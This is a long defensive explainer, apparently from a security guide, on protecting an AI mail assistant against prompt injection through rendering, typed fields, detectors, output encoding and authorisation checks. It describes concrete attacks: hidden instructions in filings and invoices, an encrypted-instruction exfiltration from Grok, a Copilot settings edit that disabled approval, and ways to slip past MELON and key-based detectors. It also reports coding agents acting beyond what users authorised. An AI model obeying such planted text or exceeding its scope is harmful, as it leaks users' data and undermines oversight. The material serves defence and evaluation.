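Formatting can also hide text. In August 2026, Techdirt reported in its *prompt injection* coverage that a plaintiff without a lawyer had hidden instructions to AI tools in court filings and, after being caught, had hidden more. A year earlier, Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel had warned that an AI assistant summarising a brief reads the whole text layer, including white text on a white background that a judge never sees.

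Stripping the HTML tags from an email leaves hidden white text in place, so the program has to work out what the message would look like and drop comments, tiny type, text in the background colour and anything the styles hide. Since styles interact in many ways, the most dependable method is to render the message in an isolated browser without network access and keep only the text that the browser draws. Rendering is slower, and someone still has to decide how faint text must be before it is dropped.

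An attacker can write the instruction in visible text, but then the user can read it too. The fake invoices that Sublime Security found in October contained hidden text for the AI, presumably because the financial controller would also read the email.

### Recognising the whole input

The last step, parsing against a schema, has a theoretical basis in language-theoretic security (LangSec), which Len Sassaman and Meredith Patterson presented in 2011. LangSec treats input much like a program, because input determines what the software reading it does. *CBCL* (2026), a LangSec-based message format for AI agents, summarises the founding argument that exploitable errors become more likely when the complexity of the input language doesn't match what the parser can recognise, and that attackers can then use the parser's unintended behaviour to run computations of their own.

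The LangSec remedy is a recogniser, a parser that follows a formal grammar and accepts or rejects the entire input before any other code acts on it. The grammar should be simple enough that a developer can verify that two parsers accept the same inputs and interpret them the same way. In an Android flaw found in 2013, the code that verified an app's signature and the code that installed the app interpreted ZIP archives differently when they contained two files of the same name. An attacker could therefore have the genuine file verified and the other one installed.

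JSON, a text format that many tools use for their results, has a similar problem, since parsers can differ over which value to keep when a field name appears twice. A strict schema check rejects duplicates, unknown fields and values outside the permitted range, but developers often do less. In *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, Von Hippel and Miyazono describe the usual approach to structured model output: ask the model for an object with certain fields, try to parse the reply, and force the result into the expected type. Depending on the code, an invalid reply can then pass as an object with the right fields but undefined values.

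No such grammar is available for the body of an email. A grammar can describe dates, addresses and account numbers, but the body may contain any sentence in any language, with spelling mistakes and pasted fragments, and the assistant has to accept all of it. The form of a sentence also doesn't show whether it is an attack, since an injection can be worded as an ordinary request. Von Hippel and Miyazono call AI security "inherently" a language-theoretic problem. They make a good case for tool calls and structured output, where someone can write the grammar, but for prose, LangSec mainly explains why the problem is so hard.

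### How much a typed field can carry

A developer can still avoid passing the prose on. One model call reads the email and fills in a few fields, and only those fields reach the part of the system that acts. Systems that split reading from acting have costs of their own, but their protection depends on how narrow the fields are. If a record has $k$ fields and field $i$ allows $n_i$ values, the record carries at most

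$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log_2 n_i$$

bits. A yes/no field carries one bit, and a choice among eight values carries three. Free text of 200 characters, drawn from the 95 printable ASCII characters, can carry about 1,314 bits. More to the point, it has room for two or three sentences of instructions.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* labels each value with a trust level and a type. The types are ordered by how much information they can carry, from yes/no to a fixed set of choices to free text. When an isolated model answers a yes/no question about an untrusted email, a policy may let the answer influence a sensitive action, because the sender contributed at most one bit. The policy can still block a free-text answer from the same email.

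*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) tests three agents in which only numbers, yes/no values and choices from a fixed list can pass from the model that reads untrusted text to the model that acts. In the scheduling test, the reading model converts a correspondent's emails into a list of predefined time slots, so the acting model never reads the emails.

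| Agent | What replaced the untrusted text | Attack success, before and after | Tasks completed without an attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each review | 31.7% → 0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
| Scheduling by email | Time slots from a fixed list | 63.0% → 0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |
| Bug fixing | Bug category, file numbers, line numbers | 98.9% → 0% | 68.3% → 45.0% |

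The score of 0% follows from the design, since no wording of an email can add a value to the list of time slots. Such a score would normally be weak evidence because the attacks were fixed texts. The bug-fixing agent lost about a third of its successes because programmers explain bugs in prose, much of which doesn't fit into categories and line numbers.

Numbers in this design need a limited range. Jacob and colleagues reason that an integer can't contain a command because a command needs free text. That is true of a score from 0 to 10, but an integer of about 400 digits can encode the same 200 characters as before, and Graves's results show that some models will decode such encodings when told how. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists for this reason. The scheduling agent also copied a free-text meeting description into the user's calendar without reading it, so the calendar has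 to keep the description's untrusted label, as the assistant's memory does.

Finding the right fields takes work, and the bug-fixing schema needed considerable testing. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) has a model derive the fields from sample conversations that contain no attacks. Messages from outside agents can then use only these fields, many of which accept only preset values. Because the fields come from the samples, a legitimate but unusual request may not fit any of them.

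### A label that can only be wrong

The mail assistant's simplest use of a narrow type is sorting the inbox. A model call without tools reads one email and returns one of three labels, "urgent", "normal" or "spam". Ordinary code checks the answer against those three words and replaces anything else with "normal". The sender therefore has at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits of influence. A stranger can still get an advertisement marked urgent, but the label can't contain a command.

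The limit holds only if each call reads a single message. If one call labels fifty emails together, a malicious one can change the labels on the other forty-nine and send a bank's fraud warning to the spam folder. The developer also has to consider what each label triggers. If urgent mail rings the user's phone at night, any stranger can make it ring by sending an email that gets labeled urgent. Even a yes/no field can enable fraud if it decides whether to pay an invoice.

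A well-formed value can also be false. European account numbers contain check digits that catch most typing errors, but a criminal's account is real, so its number also passes the check. The program can only detect the fraud by comparing the number with one from a trusted source, such as the supplier's existing record. Jacob and colleagues likewise say that their method does not protect against misleading data.

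Most of what users want from the assistant doesn't fit into fields. They want to know, for example, what a client is unhappy about or what changed between two drafts of a contract. The model has to read the prose for those tasks, and the earlier checks can only ensure that it reads roughly what the user would see.

### Text that only the model can decode

Even that assurance fails if the model can decode something that the checks can't. *Zero-click Grok data theft*, published by the security firm Adversa AI on 20 August 2026, describes an attack on xAI's chatbot, Grok. A web page contained encrypted instructions, the material needed to decrypt them, and a request to do so in Python. The user only had to ask Grok to summarise the page. Grok decrypted the instructions in its sandbox, the isolated environment where it runs code, and followed them. Without warning the user or asking for confirmation,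 it put the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and prompts from the conversation into a web address and opened it, which sent them to the attacker's server.

Adversa AI reported the attack to xAI on 3 June. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no specifics and no date for a fix, and it did not reply to further messages on 4 and 10 August. The attack still worked on 19 August. SpaceX, which acquired xAI earlier in 2026, did not respond to The Register's request for comment for its article *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*.

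The page contained everything an input filter needed to decode the text, but the filter would have had to run the cipher, and filters of this kind classify text without executing anything. Decoding before validation works when the developer knows which decodings later components will apply. Grok's sandbox could run any program, so no finite list of decodings would have been enough. Cryptographers have proved a general limit of this kind for filters with less computing power than the model they protect.

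The request to decrypt was still readable, so a filter could look for it. Adversa AI advises that an unreadable block with decryption instructions should prompt review, but never automatic blocking. Its lead researcher, Rony Utevsky, told The Register that an attacker might also split an instruction across several pages or tool results and have the sandbox join the pieces, though the firm has not demonstrated this.

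Adversa AI thinks the model followed the instructions in the text because they arrived as the output of code it had just run, which it is more likely to follow than a web page. The demonstration doesn't rule out other causes, but source labels would help either way. The script's output would inherit the page's untrusted label, and ordinary code could then stop the agent from opening the address. Adversa AI also recommends reading untrusted content in a context without tools or credentials and returning only structured data to a context that has them. If the user wants a summary, which is prose rather than structured data, the program can show it directly to the user as plain text and keep it out of the context that can send mail.

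## Detectors that look for injected instructions

Format checks can't determine whether a sentence in an email is an attack. Many developers therefore also run the text through a detector, a trained model that labels text as safe or unsafe. In the mail assistant, the detector sits between the mail tool and the model's context. If it flags an email, the program either drops the email or stops and asks the user. Detectors are the easiest defence to add because neither the agent nor its model has to change.

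### Examples, a score and a threshold

Most detectors start from a small language model that reads text but doesn't write it. The developer collects examples, labels each one benign or malicious, and trains the model to predict the label. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, Meta's documentation for the larger of two detectors it released in 2025, describes a typical training set. The benign examples are web text and ordinary prompts and instructions, while the malicious ones include known injections and jailbreaks. Meta also added synthetic injections and data from attacks on earlier versions.

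The trained model gives each text $x$ a score $s(x)$ between 0 and 1, and the program flags the text if the score reaches a threshold $\tau$, often 0.5. Two rates describe the result:

$$\text{TPR}(\tau) = P(s(x) \ge \tau \mid x \text{ malicious}), \qquad \text{FPR}(\tau) = P(s(x) \ge \tau \mid x \text{ benign}).$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks that the detector catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that it flags. A higher threshold can lower both rates but never raise either.

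The labels determine what the detector learns to look for. The first Prompt Guard had a separate label for text that might lead a model to follow instructions unintentionally. Meta found this category too broad to be useful and dropped it. Version 2 counts a text as malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. An email that asks for a copy of the latest contract doesn't try to override earlier instructions, so it falls outside the definition even if a stranger wrote it to get the assistant to send the contract.

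Prompt Guard 2 reads 512 tokens at a time (a few hundred words), so Meta advises developers to split longer texts and scan all the pieces. A program that scans only the first 512 tokens of a long email leaves the rest unchecked.

### Four detectors on fixed attacks

Researchers usually test detectors on a static attack set, a fixed collection of known attacks that aren't tailored to the defence being tested. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested four detectors on AgentDojo, the collection of simulated agent tasks, using one of its standard attack wordings. Prompt Guard, PIGuard and a detector from the security company Protect AI are open models, while Google's Model Armor is proprietary.

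Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen open detectors in October without running an agent. He replayed the correct tool calls for each AgentDojo task, which produced tool results certain to be harmless. He then replayed them with attacks planted in the data. The table's middle columns are from Nasr and colleagues' runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, and the last two are Liu's.

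| Detector | Attacked tasks where the attack succeeded | Tasks completed | Harmless tool results flagged at the default threshold | Injections caught when 1% of harmless results are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 74% | – | – |
| Protect AI, version 2 (2024) | 15% | 39% | 30.1% | 0.5% |
| PIGuard (2025) | 0% | 39% | 29.5% | 2.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger model (2025) | 26% | 72% | 0.6% | 69.4% |
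| Model Armor (2025) | 28% | 59% | not tested | not tested |

PIGuard stopped every attack, but the agent completed barely half as many tasks. For example, PIGuard flagged a banking tool's reply confirming a password change, giving it a score of 1.00. Such errors add up because an agent reads several results per task. In Liu's test, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless results, which would have interrupted 59.8% of tasks.

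Prompt Guard caught most injections in one test but prevented few attacks in the other. The threshold is a likely reason, though the attack wordings also differed. Liu set the threshold for each detector so that it flagged 1% of harmless results, while Nasr and colleagues don't report tuning it. In its own AgentDojo test, Meta chose a setting that reduced the agent's usefulness by 3%, and reports that the larger model prevented 81.2% of attacks. A developer who installs Prompt Guard with its default threshold may therefore get much less protection than the published figures suggest.

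The model behind the agent matters at least as much. Without a detector, GPT-5 Mini resisted all the fixed attacks, so the test couldn't show any benefit from adding one to that model.

Meta tells developers to move from the first Prompt Guard to version 2. Several newer open detectors have come out in 2026, some trained on tool results and documents with planted instructions. One of these, from Horizon-Labs, did best in Liu's agent tests. It caught 82.2% of AgentDojo's injections at a 1% false positive rate and flagged none of the 339 harmless results at its default threshold.

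### Training text and test text

PIGuard would have looked like the best choice on BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code with inserted attacks. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 95.1% of BIPIA's attacks but only 2.1% of AgentDojo's. Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's published training data. None contained the exact attacks used in his test, but the test attacks came from the same generator as those in the training data and were inserted into the same kinds of text.

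Liu also checked whether training on an attack helps a detector catch it when the surrounding text is new. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attacks in another collection, InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. Liu planted all 62 in product names in the database of a simulated shop. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the texts with attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those with attacks it had not. The Horizon-Labs detector caught all the texts, although Liu found none of the 62 attacks in the agent-related data it was trained on. Its training did include the same form of input, structured tool results with planted instructions.

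A published score is therefore a poor guide to how a detector will perform in the mail assistant unless the test used text like the user's mail. A developer can estimate how often a detector flags harmless text, without needing any attacks, by running it over a few thousand of the assistant's own past tool results and counting the flags. In Liu's tests, detectors that flagged many harmless results on one agent benchmark tended to do so on the other, but their ranking by attacks caught on one benchmark poorly predicted their ranking on the other.

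Cleaning the text before running the detector also helps. Removing the markup from harmless software documentation cut PIGuard's false positive rate on it from 24.6% to 5.6%. An assistant that already reduces HTML mail to its visible text gets some of this benefit without an extra step.

### A secret key as bait

Some detectors look for the effect of an injection rather than its wording. The simplest form is known-answer detection. The program picks a random string as a secret key, then asks a separate model to repeat the key and ignore the email that follows. If the reply lacks the key, the model has probably followed an instruction in the email instead, so the program flags the email.

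An ordinary model makes a mediocre detector because it resists some injections. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains the detecting model to be more vulnerable. The method alternates between two steps. In the first, an optimiser rewrites injected text so that the detecting model still repeats the key while the application's main model carries out the attacker's task. The second step trains the detecting model to fail to repeat the key on those texts but still repeat it on clean ones. The detecting model has no tools, so an injection that takes it over does no damage.

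The attacker in this design may know the main model, the detecting model and the wording of the test, but not the key. An attacker who knew the key could write an email telling the detecting model to print it, and the email would pass the test. DataSentinel flagged almost no clean text and missed at most 7% of injections across nine known kinds of attack. Plain known-answer detection missed up to 21% of optimiser-generated attacks.

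Even without the key, an attacker who knows that a model will be asked to repeat something can try to write text that leaves that request alone and redirects only the main task. Liu and colleagues also report that DataSentinel works less well when the attacker wants the application to do its usual job but get a wrong result, as with a spam message written to look legitimate to a spam filter. Such a message needs no injected instruction, so the detecting model has nothing to follow and repeats the key.

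### A second run without the user's request

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from the observation that a hijacked agent's next action depends on the injected text and hardly at all on what the user asked. MELON tests for this by running the agent twice:

1. The agent works on the user's request as usual and proposes its next tool calls.
2. A second run receives the same tool results, but a neutral prompt that normally needs no tools replaces the user's request.
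3. MELON stores any tool calls that the second run proposes.
4. It converts the calls from both runs to numerical vectors and raises an alert if a call from the first run closely resembles a stored one.

If $C$ is the set of calls that the first run now proposes, $H$ the set of stored calls and $\theta$ a similarity threshold, the rule is

$$\text{alert} \iff \text{there are } c \in C,\ h \in H \text{ with } \text{sim}(c, h) > \theta.$$

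Suppose the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, and one email tells the assistant to forward a contract. If both runs propose forwarding the contract, the user's request can't be the reason. MELON keeps the second run's calls from earlier steps because that run has no user task to finish and may follow the email's instruction sooner. It ignores calls that appear only in the second run, because many injections fail when the real request is in the prompt, and stopping the agent for those would interrupt the user unnecessarily.

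Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker can't see what goes into and out of the model inside the agent. Nasr and colleagues point to a second, implicit assumption, that the attacker doesn't know the neutral prompt, which is a request to summarize the tool results. An attacker who knows this can send an email containing a command that applies only when the task is something else, so the second run produces no matching call.

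On the fixed AgentDojo attacks, MELON cut the attack success rate from 30% of attacked tasks to zero with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 35% to 23% with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. It also reduced the share of tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 58%. In another comparison, using GPT-4o-mini, Wang and colleagues found that MELON stopped nearly all attacks that made the agent call a different tool, but barely helped when the planted text changed a value, such as an account number, in a call the user had requested. That call appears only in the run with the user's request, so MELON has no match to detect. A fake invoice therefore gets past MELON for much the same reason it gets past DataSentinel.

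### "Delete file 13"

In Nasr and colleagues' tests, one attack that got past Protect AI's detector was a note claiming that company policy required the agent to delete a temporary tracking file, number 13, after rescheduling a meeting. The note would be an attack if a stranger wrote it and the user only wanted to move the meeting, but deleting the file would be part of the job if the office really had this rule and the user had asked the agent to follow the office's procedures for moving meetings.

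A detector that receives only the passage has to give it the same score in both cases, so no threshold can separate them. Better training doesn't help, because the information needed to tell the cases apart isn't in the text.

Showing the detector the user's request, the obvious remedy, did not work well in two tests. Liu asked two general-purpose models with 7 and 8 billion parameters whether each tool result tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. At a 1% false positive rate, they caught between 54% and 78% of the injections in the two agent benchmarks, fewer than the best specialised detectors caught without seeing the request. Adding the request to the input of Sheltron, a small detector built for agents, raised the share of harmless results it flagged in the simulated shop and a simulated airline from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe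 this use, so the increase may reflect the unfamiliar input more than the value of context.

Even the request isn't always enough, because a judge would still have to know whether the office has such a rule and who wrote the note. Users also sometimes ask an agent to follow the instructions in a file, for example to set up software. Wang and colleagues classified 34 of 41 published defences as unable to support tasks where the right action depends on what the agent reads while working.

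### A million documents a day

Because attacks are rare compared with harmless documents, most of a detector's alerts can be false even when its error rates are low. Suppose a company's assistants read a million documents a day, of which 100 are malicious. A detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% catches 95 attacks and misses 5. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless documents, producing 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than 1% of the 10,094 alerts are real attacks.

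With $\pi$ as the share of documents that are malicious, the general formula is

$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{\text{TPR} \cdot \pi}{\text{TPR} \cdot \pi + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-\pi)}.$$

When attacks are this rare, the result is close to $\pi$ times the ratio of TPR to FPR. Raising the threshold makes alerts more likely to be correct only if it cuts false alarms by a larger proportion than detections. The second and third rows below use assumed rates to show a threshold change that works well. The last two rows apply rates that Liu measured for PIGuard on AgentDojo to the same million documents.

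| Setting | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example: 95% caught, 1% false positives | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Higher threshold: 80% caught, 0.1% false positives | 80 | 20 | 1,000 | 7% |
| Higher still: 50% caught, 0.01% false positives | 50 | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| PIGuard, default: about 74% caught, 20% false positives | 74 | 26 | 199,980 | 0.04% |
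| PIGuard, stricter: 2.1% caught, 1% false positives | 2 | 98 | 9,999 | 0.02% |

The stricter setting removes 95% of PIGuard's false alarms but also 97% of its detections, so an alert becomes even less likely to be real. On this kind of text, PIGuard doesn't score attacks higher than harmless results reliably enough for any threshold to work well.

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found the same difficulty with harmless text about security, such as questions about system prompts or explanations of an attack. At the default threshold of 0.5, Protect AI's detector caught 85.8% of attacks in their main test and flagged 21.6% of this harmless text. Lowering the threshold to 0.002 raised the figures to 91.3% and 32.2%. A detector they trained gave nearly a third of the harmless security texts a score of 0.9 or more, so a moderately higher threshold would still have flagged them. Adding similar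 harmless examples to the training data nearly eliminated the errors on texts the researchers had written themselves, but left many on texts from public collections. These sets concentrate difficult cases, so ordinary mail would trigger fewer alarms, though a security team's inbox might resemble them.

For half the alerts in the worked example to be real, the detector could flag no more than about one in 10,500 harmless documents. Current tests are too small to establish a rate that low. Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 1,533 harmless results from the simulated shop and airline. If those results are independent, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.2% by the usual 95% standard, which would mean 2,000 false alarms a day in the example.

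Even a low error rate per email can also produce frequent false warnings for the user. If the assistant reads 20 harmless emails to write a morning summary, and the detector flags each one independently with a probability of 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. A user who gets false warnings that often will probably learn to click through them.

### Delay, and what to do with an alert

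A small detector takes little computing time. Meta found that the larger Prompt Guard 2 model took 92.4 milliseconds to check 512 tokens on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and the smaller one took 19.3 milliseconds. At that speed, the larger model would need about 26 hours on one processor to check a million short emails, so two processors could handle that many each day. MELON takes much more computing time because it runs the agent's own model again. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, it took 1.9 times as long as the undefended agent and used 2.1 times as many input tokens.

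At these prices, a small detector is worth using as a first filter against known attacks, such as a mass mailing that reuses published wording. Whether the program should drop flagged mail automatically depends on the false positive rate. At 1%, the company in the example would lose almost 10,000 legitimate documents a day. Automatic dropping also lets outsiders suppress information, since someone could keep the assistant from reading a web page by posting suspicious wording in a comment under it.

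Alerts can instead start investigations, but people can't read all of them. At 30 seconds each, the 10,094 alerts would take 84 hours a day. Ordinary code can first narrow the list to cases where the agent went on to attempt a sensitive action, such as writing to a new recipient. Suppose this happens after the agent reads 10,000 of the million documents, including all 100 malicious ones. If the detector's rates are the same for this group, it raises 95 real alerts and 99 false ones, so about half the alerts a reviewer reads are real. The review tool, like any log viewer, should show the flagged text as plain text.

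An email that passes the detector should keep its untrusted label and the restrictions that come with it. The detector in the example misses five attacks a day even when attackers don't try to evade it, and attackers who adapt their text to a detector usually get through.

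## Model output passed to browsers, databases, shells and tools

An email that gets past the detector does harm only when a program acts on what the model wrote after reading it. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, an entry in its top-ten list of risks in LLM applications, covers applications that pass this output on without proper checks. Anyone who can influence the prompt, which for the mail assistant includes everyone who knows the address, can also influence the output. OWASP therefore compares improper handling to giving users "indirect access to additional functionality".

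In one OWASP scenario, a chatbot passes its reply directly to an extension that also has administrative functions, and the extension shuts down for maintenance. The chatbot's visitors have no administrative rights, but they can influence its replies. OWASP advises developers to treat the model like any other user and validate whatever it sends to backend code, and the checks needed depend on where the output goes.

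### Web pages

The mail assistant's interface converts the model's Markdown to HTML. Many Markdown converters let raw HTML through, so if an email gets the model to repeat a script in its summary, that script can end up on the page. In this attack, called cross-site scripting (XSS), the browser runs the script in the user's logged-in session, and the script can read any mail the page can open.

Escaping is enough for plain text. The program replaces each `<` with `&lt;`, so the browser displays the bracket instead of starting a tag. Formatted text needs some real tags, so the program uses a sanitiser, which parses the HTML and keeps only the tags and attributes on an allow-list, such as paragraphs, lists and links that begin with https. The sanitiser has to run after the Markdown conversion, because the conversion creates new tags.

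OWASP also recommends a strict content security policy, a set of rules that the server sends with the page and the browser enforces. If the policy forbids scripts written directly into the page, the browser won't run one that the sanitiser missed. The policy can also restrict remote images, which can be used to leak data. It doesn't apply to email the assistant sends, because recipients' mail programs display it, so text in an HTML message needs its own escaping.

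### Databases

Code that inserts model output into a SQL query string is vulnerable to SQL injection. If the developer wrote the query, parameterising it prevents this, just as it does for web form input. But many applications have the model write the whole query so that people can ask questions in ordinary language. Parameters can't help there, because the model supplies the SQL code as well as the data. OWASP gives the example of a user who asks such a tool to delete every table.

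A fixed set of queries is safer. The mail assistant might have one that finds messages by sender and date, and the model would only choose the query and fill in the values. If users need more freedom, the application can run queries the model writes under a read-only account, so that the database rejects any deletion. A read-only query can still return somebody else's mail, so the account should have access only to the current user's rows, with limits on running time and result size.

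### Shell commands

A shell reads a line of text and runs the commands in it. Some punctuation starts a second command, and command substitution runs an inner command first and inserts its output into the outer one. A program that approves commands by their first words can therefore approve a line that starts with a harmless command but also contains a harmful one.

Zechner (2025), in *I was 40+ years old when Claude hacked itself*, reproduced the prompt that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to deal with this problem. Claude Code used it to have a small model extract the opening words of each command and report any command hidden behind them. One example in the prompt was a request to list file changes that would also have sent a file of secrets to an outside server. Although the shell interprets commands by exact rules, this check relies on a model's judgment and can miss a command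 that the shell will run.

Ordinary code can avoid the shell by starting one fixed program and passing it a list of arguments. Punctuation inside an argument then has no special meaning, much as in a parameterised query. But the program still interprets its arguments. Many programs treat an argument that begins with a hyphen as an option, and some options run other programs, so the developer should fix the options and let the model supply only values.

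A coding agent can't do its job with a handful of fixed commands, so it needs a sandbox that restricts every command to certain files and network addresses. Credentials that never enter the sandbox can't leak from it, as Willison notes in a post on the sandboxes in Anthropic's products.

An agent that writes files may be able to run commands even without a shell tool. In August 2025, Microsoft fixed CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in the GitHub Copilot coding assistant. The agent could edit files in the user's project without asking, including the editor's settings file. An injection could make the agent add a line to that file that turned off approval for its actions, after which it could run any command on the user's computer. Files that configure the agent, or that another program will execute, need stricter rules than ordinary documents.

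### Server-side fetches and file paths

If the assistant runs on a company server and opens a link, the request comes from inside the company's network. An attacker can therefore send an email containing a link that the attacker could not open directly, such as one to an internal administration page or to the cloud service that issues the server's credentials. This attack is called server-side request forgery (SSRF).

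A harmless-looking hostname can point to an internal machine, so the program has to look up the numerical address, reject private and local ranges, and connect to that same address. If it looks up the hostname again, the attacker's name server can return a different address. The program must also repeat the check after every redirect. A company can add protection by sending all such requests through a proxy with no route to its internal systems.

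File paths need a similar check on the final destination. Code should resolve shortcuts such as `..` and then test whether the result lies inside the permitted folder. Early versions of Claude Code compared only the beginning of the path, so a folder whose name started with the same characters also passed. Anthropic fixed this flaw, CVE-2025-54794, in version 0.2.111. The mail assistant can avoid the problem by accepting only an attachment number from the model and looking up the file in code.

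### Why one clean-up step can't serve every sink

Cleaning the model's output once, before it goes anywhere, can make it wrong for some destinations. For example, HTML escaping turns the apostrophe in the surname O'Brien into `&#39;`. A browser shows the name correctly, but a database search looks for a customer called `O&#39;Brien` and finds nobody.

The result is worse in a shell, where an ampersand ends a command and a hash sign begins a comment. A search for `O&#39;Brien` becomes a search for `O`, and the shell ignores the rest. The escaping that made the name safe for HTML added both characters.

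The program should keep the model's original text and escape it just before use, in the code that passes it to the browser, database, shell or tool. OWASP calls this context-aware output encoding. Even a single web page has several contexts, since text inside a script follows different rules from text in a paragraph. Deleting every character that is dangerous in any context would damage names, web addresses and ordinary prose, and it still wouldn't make an internal address safe to fetch.

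### What a schema guarantees

When the model calls a tool, it writes the tool's name and arguments in a set format, usually JSON. Constrained decoding enforces that format. At each step the model assigns a probability $p(t \mid s)$ to every possible next token $t$, given the text $s$ so far. Code works out the set $A(s)$ of tokens that can still lead to a valid result and rules out the rest:

$$p'(t \mid s) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(t \mid s)}{\sum_{t' \in A(s)} p(t' \mid s)} & \text{if } t \in A(s), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

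The output always fits the grammar unless a length limit cuts it off. Developers therefore don't have to guess how to repair malformed calls, and the output can't name unknown tools or include extra fields.

The method can also force a wrong answer. If the schema requires a recipient and none is suitable, the model still has to produce one, so the schema needs to let the model return nothing. The tool's own code should validate the arguments again, because some calls may reach it without going through the constrained model.

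Suppose the mail assistant's send tool requires one well-formed address, a subject of up to 200 characters, a body of up to 5,000, and attachment numbers that exist in the user's mailbox. The user asks for a summary of the morning's mail. One email, written by an attacker, tells the assistant to forward the latest contract, and the model calls the send tool with the attacker's address, a polite sentence and the contract's number. Every field is valid, and none of the remedies for browsers, databases or shells applies, because the mail service is correctly handling a valid request.

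### Whether anyone authorised the call

The program therefore needs a second check, which asks whether this user, in this task, authorised this action with these arguments. Write $f$ for the tool, $x$ for its arguments, $u$ for the user and $t$ for the task. The rule is

$$\text{run } f(x) \iff \text{valid}_f(x) \ \text{ and } \ \text{authorised}(u, t, f, x).$$

A user who asks for a summary has not authorised any outgoing mail, so a call to send email fails whatever its arguments. The instruction "Send Maria the signed contract" authorises one message, to one person, with one attachment. The same call should fail if it comes from a colleague who isn't allowed to see the contract.

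Ordinary code can enforce some of this authorisation. When the user clicks "Reply", the program can take the recipient from the message on screen and leave the model to write only the body. It can also build a new schema for each task that lists only the recipients the user chose, so the model can't name anyone else. If the attacker wrote the email, though, the reply goes to the attacker with the user's full authority, and only the body can leak information.

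Persuasive wording can't override a rule enforced in code, but someone has to specify the permissions in advance. The rule engines *Cedar* and *OpenFGA* use written policies and stored relationships to return permit or deny. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) uses both to test whether guardrail models respect authorisation, placing each scenario in four authorisation contexts. One of the guardrails, PolicyGuard, gave invalid output on 67 of the 160 test inputs. A program that relies on such a model needs a default for when it receives no valid verdict, and the safe default is to refuse.

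Users rarely write policies before asking for help. One compromise is to have a model predict which permissions a request needs, then have code remove the others. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), a small fine-tuned classifier removed at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku, given a few examples, did so in 11%, but it also left more risky permissions in place. Users will probably want to turn the feature off if their assistant fails one task in ten for lack of a permission.

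### Models that judge actions

Coding agents have gone further and let a model decide which tool calls to allow. Claude Code's auto mode sends tool calls to a classifier where the agent would otherwise have asked the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, code first allows read-only tools, calls that match the user's own narrow rules, and edits inside the project folder. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands and web requests. A fast first pass gives a yes or no, and a slower pass with written reasoning reconsiders whatever the first one flagged.

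The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Code removes the agent's explanations, so that they can't bias the classifier toward approving an action, and the tool results, where an injection would be. This works well for the mail assistant, because the classifier doesn't need the email's text to detect that a call to send a contract doesn't match the user's request for a summary.

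In Anthropic's first published tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's staff. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as covered by the user's consent. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite its history.

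*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness in the approval checkers of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The tasks were routine, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and many requests left it unclear whose files the user meant. The three checkers let through 54%, 93% and 80% of the actions outside the permitted scope. They blocked authorised actions about as often as forbidden ones.

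For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the checkers lacked the rule that forbade the action, because it appeared in neither the request nor any tool output. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request specifying which environment, owner and component the request covered, and resubmitted the same actions.

| Checker | Forbidden actions approved, before and after | Authorised actions blocked, before and after |
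|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The starting figures differ a little from the first test because the checkers sometimes return different verdicts on the same action. Claude Code's checker made 13 mistakes on the 24 forbidden actions in one pass, 10 in another and 16 in a third.

Stronger models didn't help. Claude Opus 5.5 seemed to improve Claude Code's results, but only because it refused to answer in the second stage, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. Adding a sentence that stated the scope also changed what the agents attempted, and none of them proposed a forbidden action in 384 complete runs.

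These sentences came from the benchmark's own answer key, so real users would do worse. The forbidden actions were also all accidental. In the runs with planted injections, no agent proposed an action outside the user's scope, so those runs couldn't show how well the checkers stop an attack.

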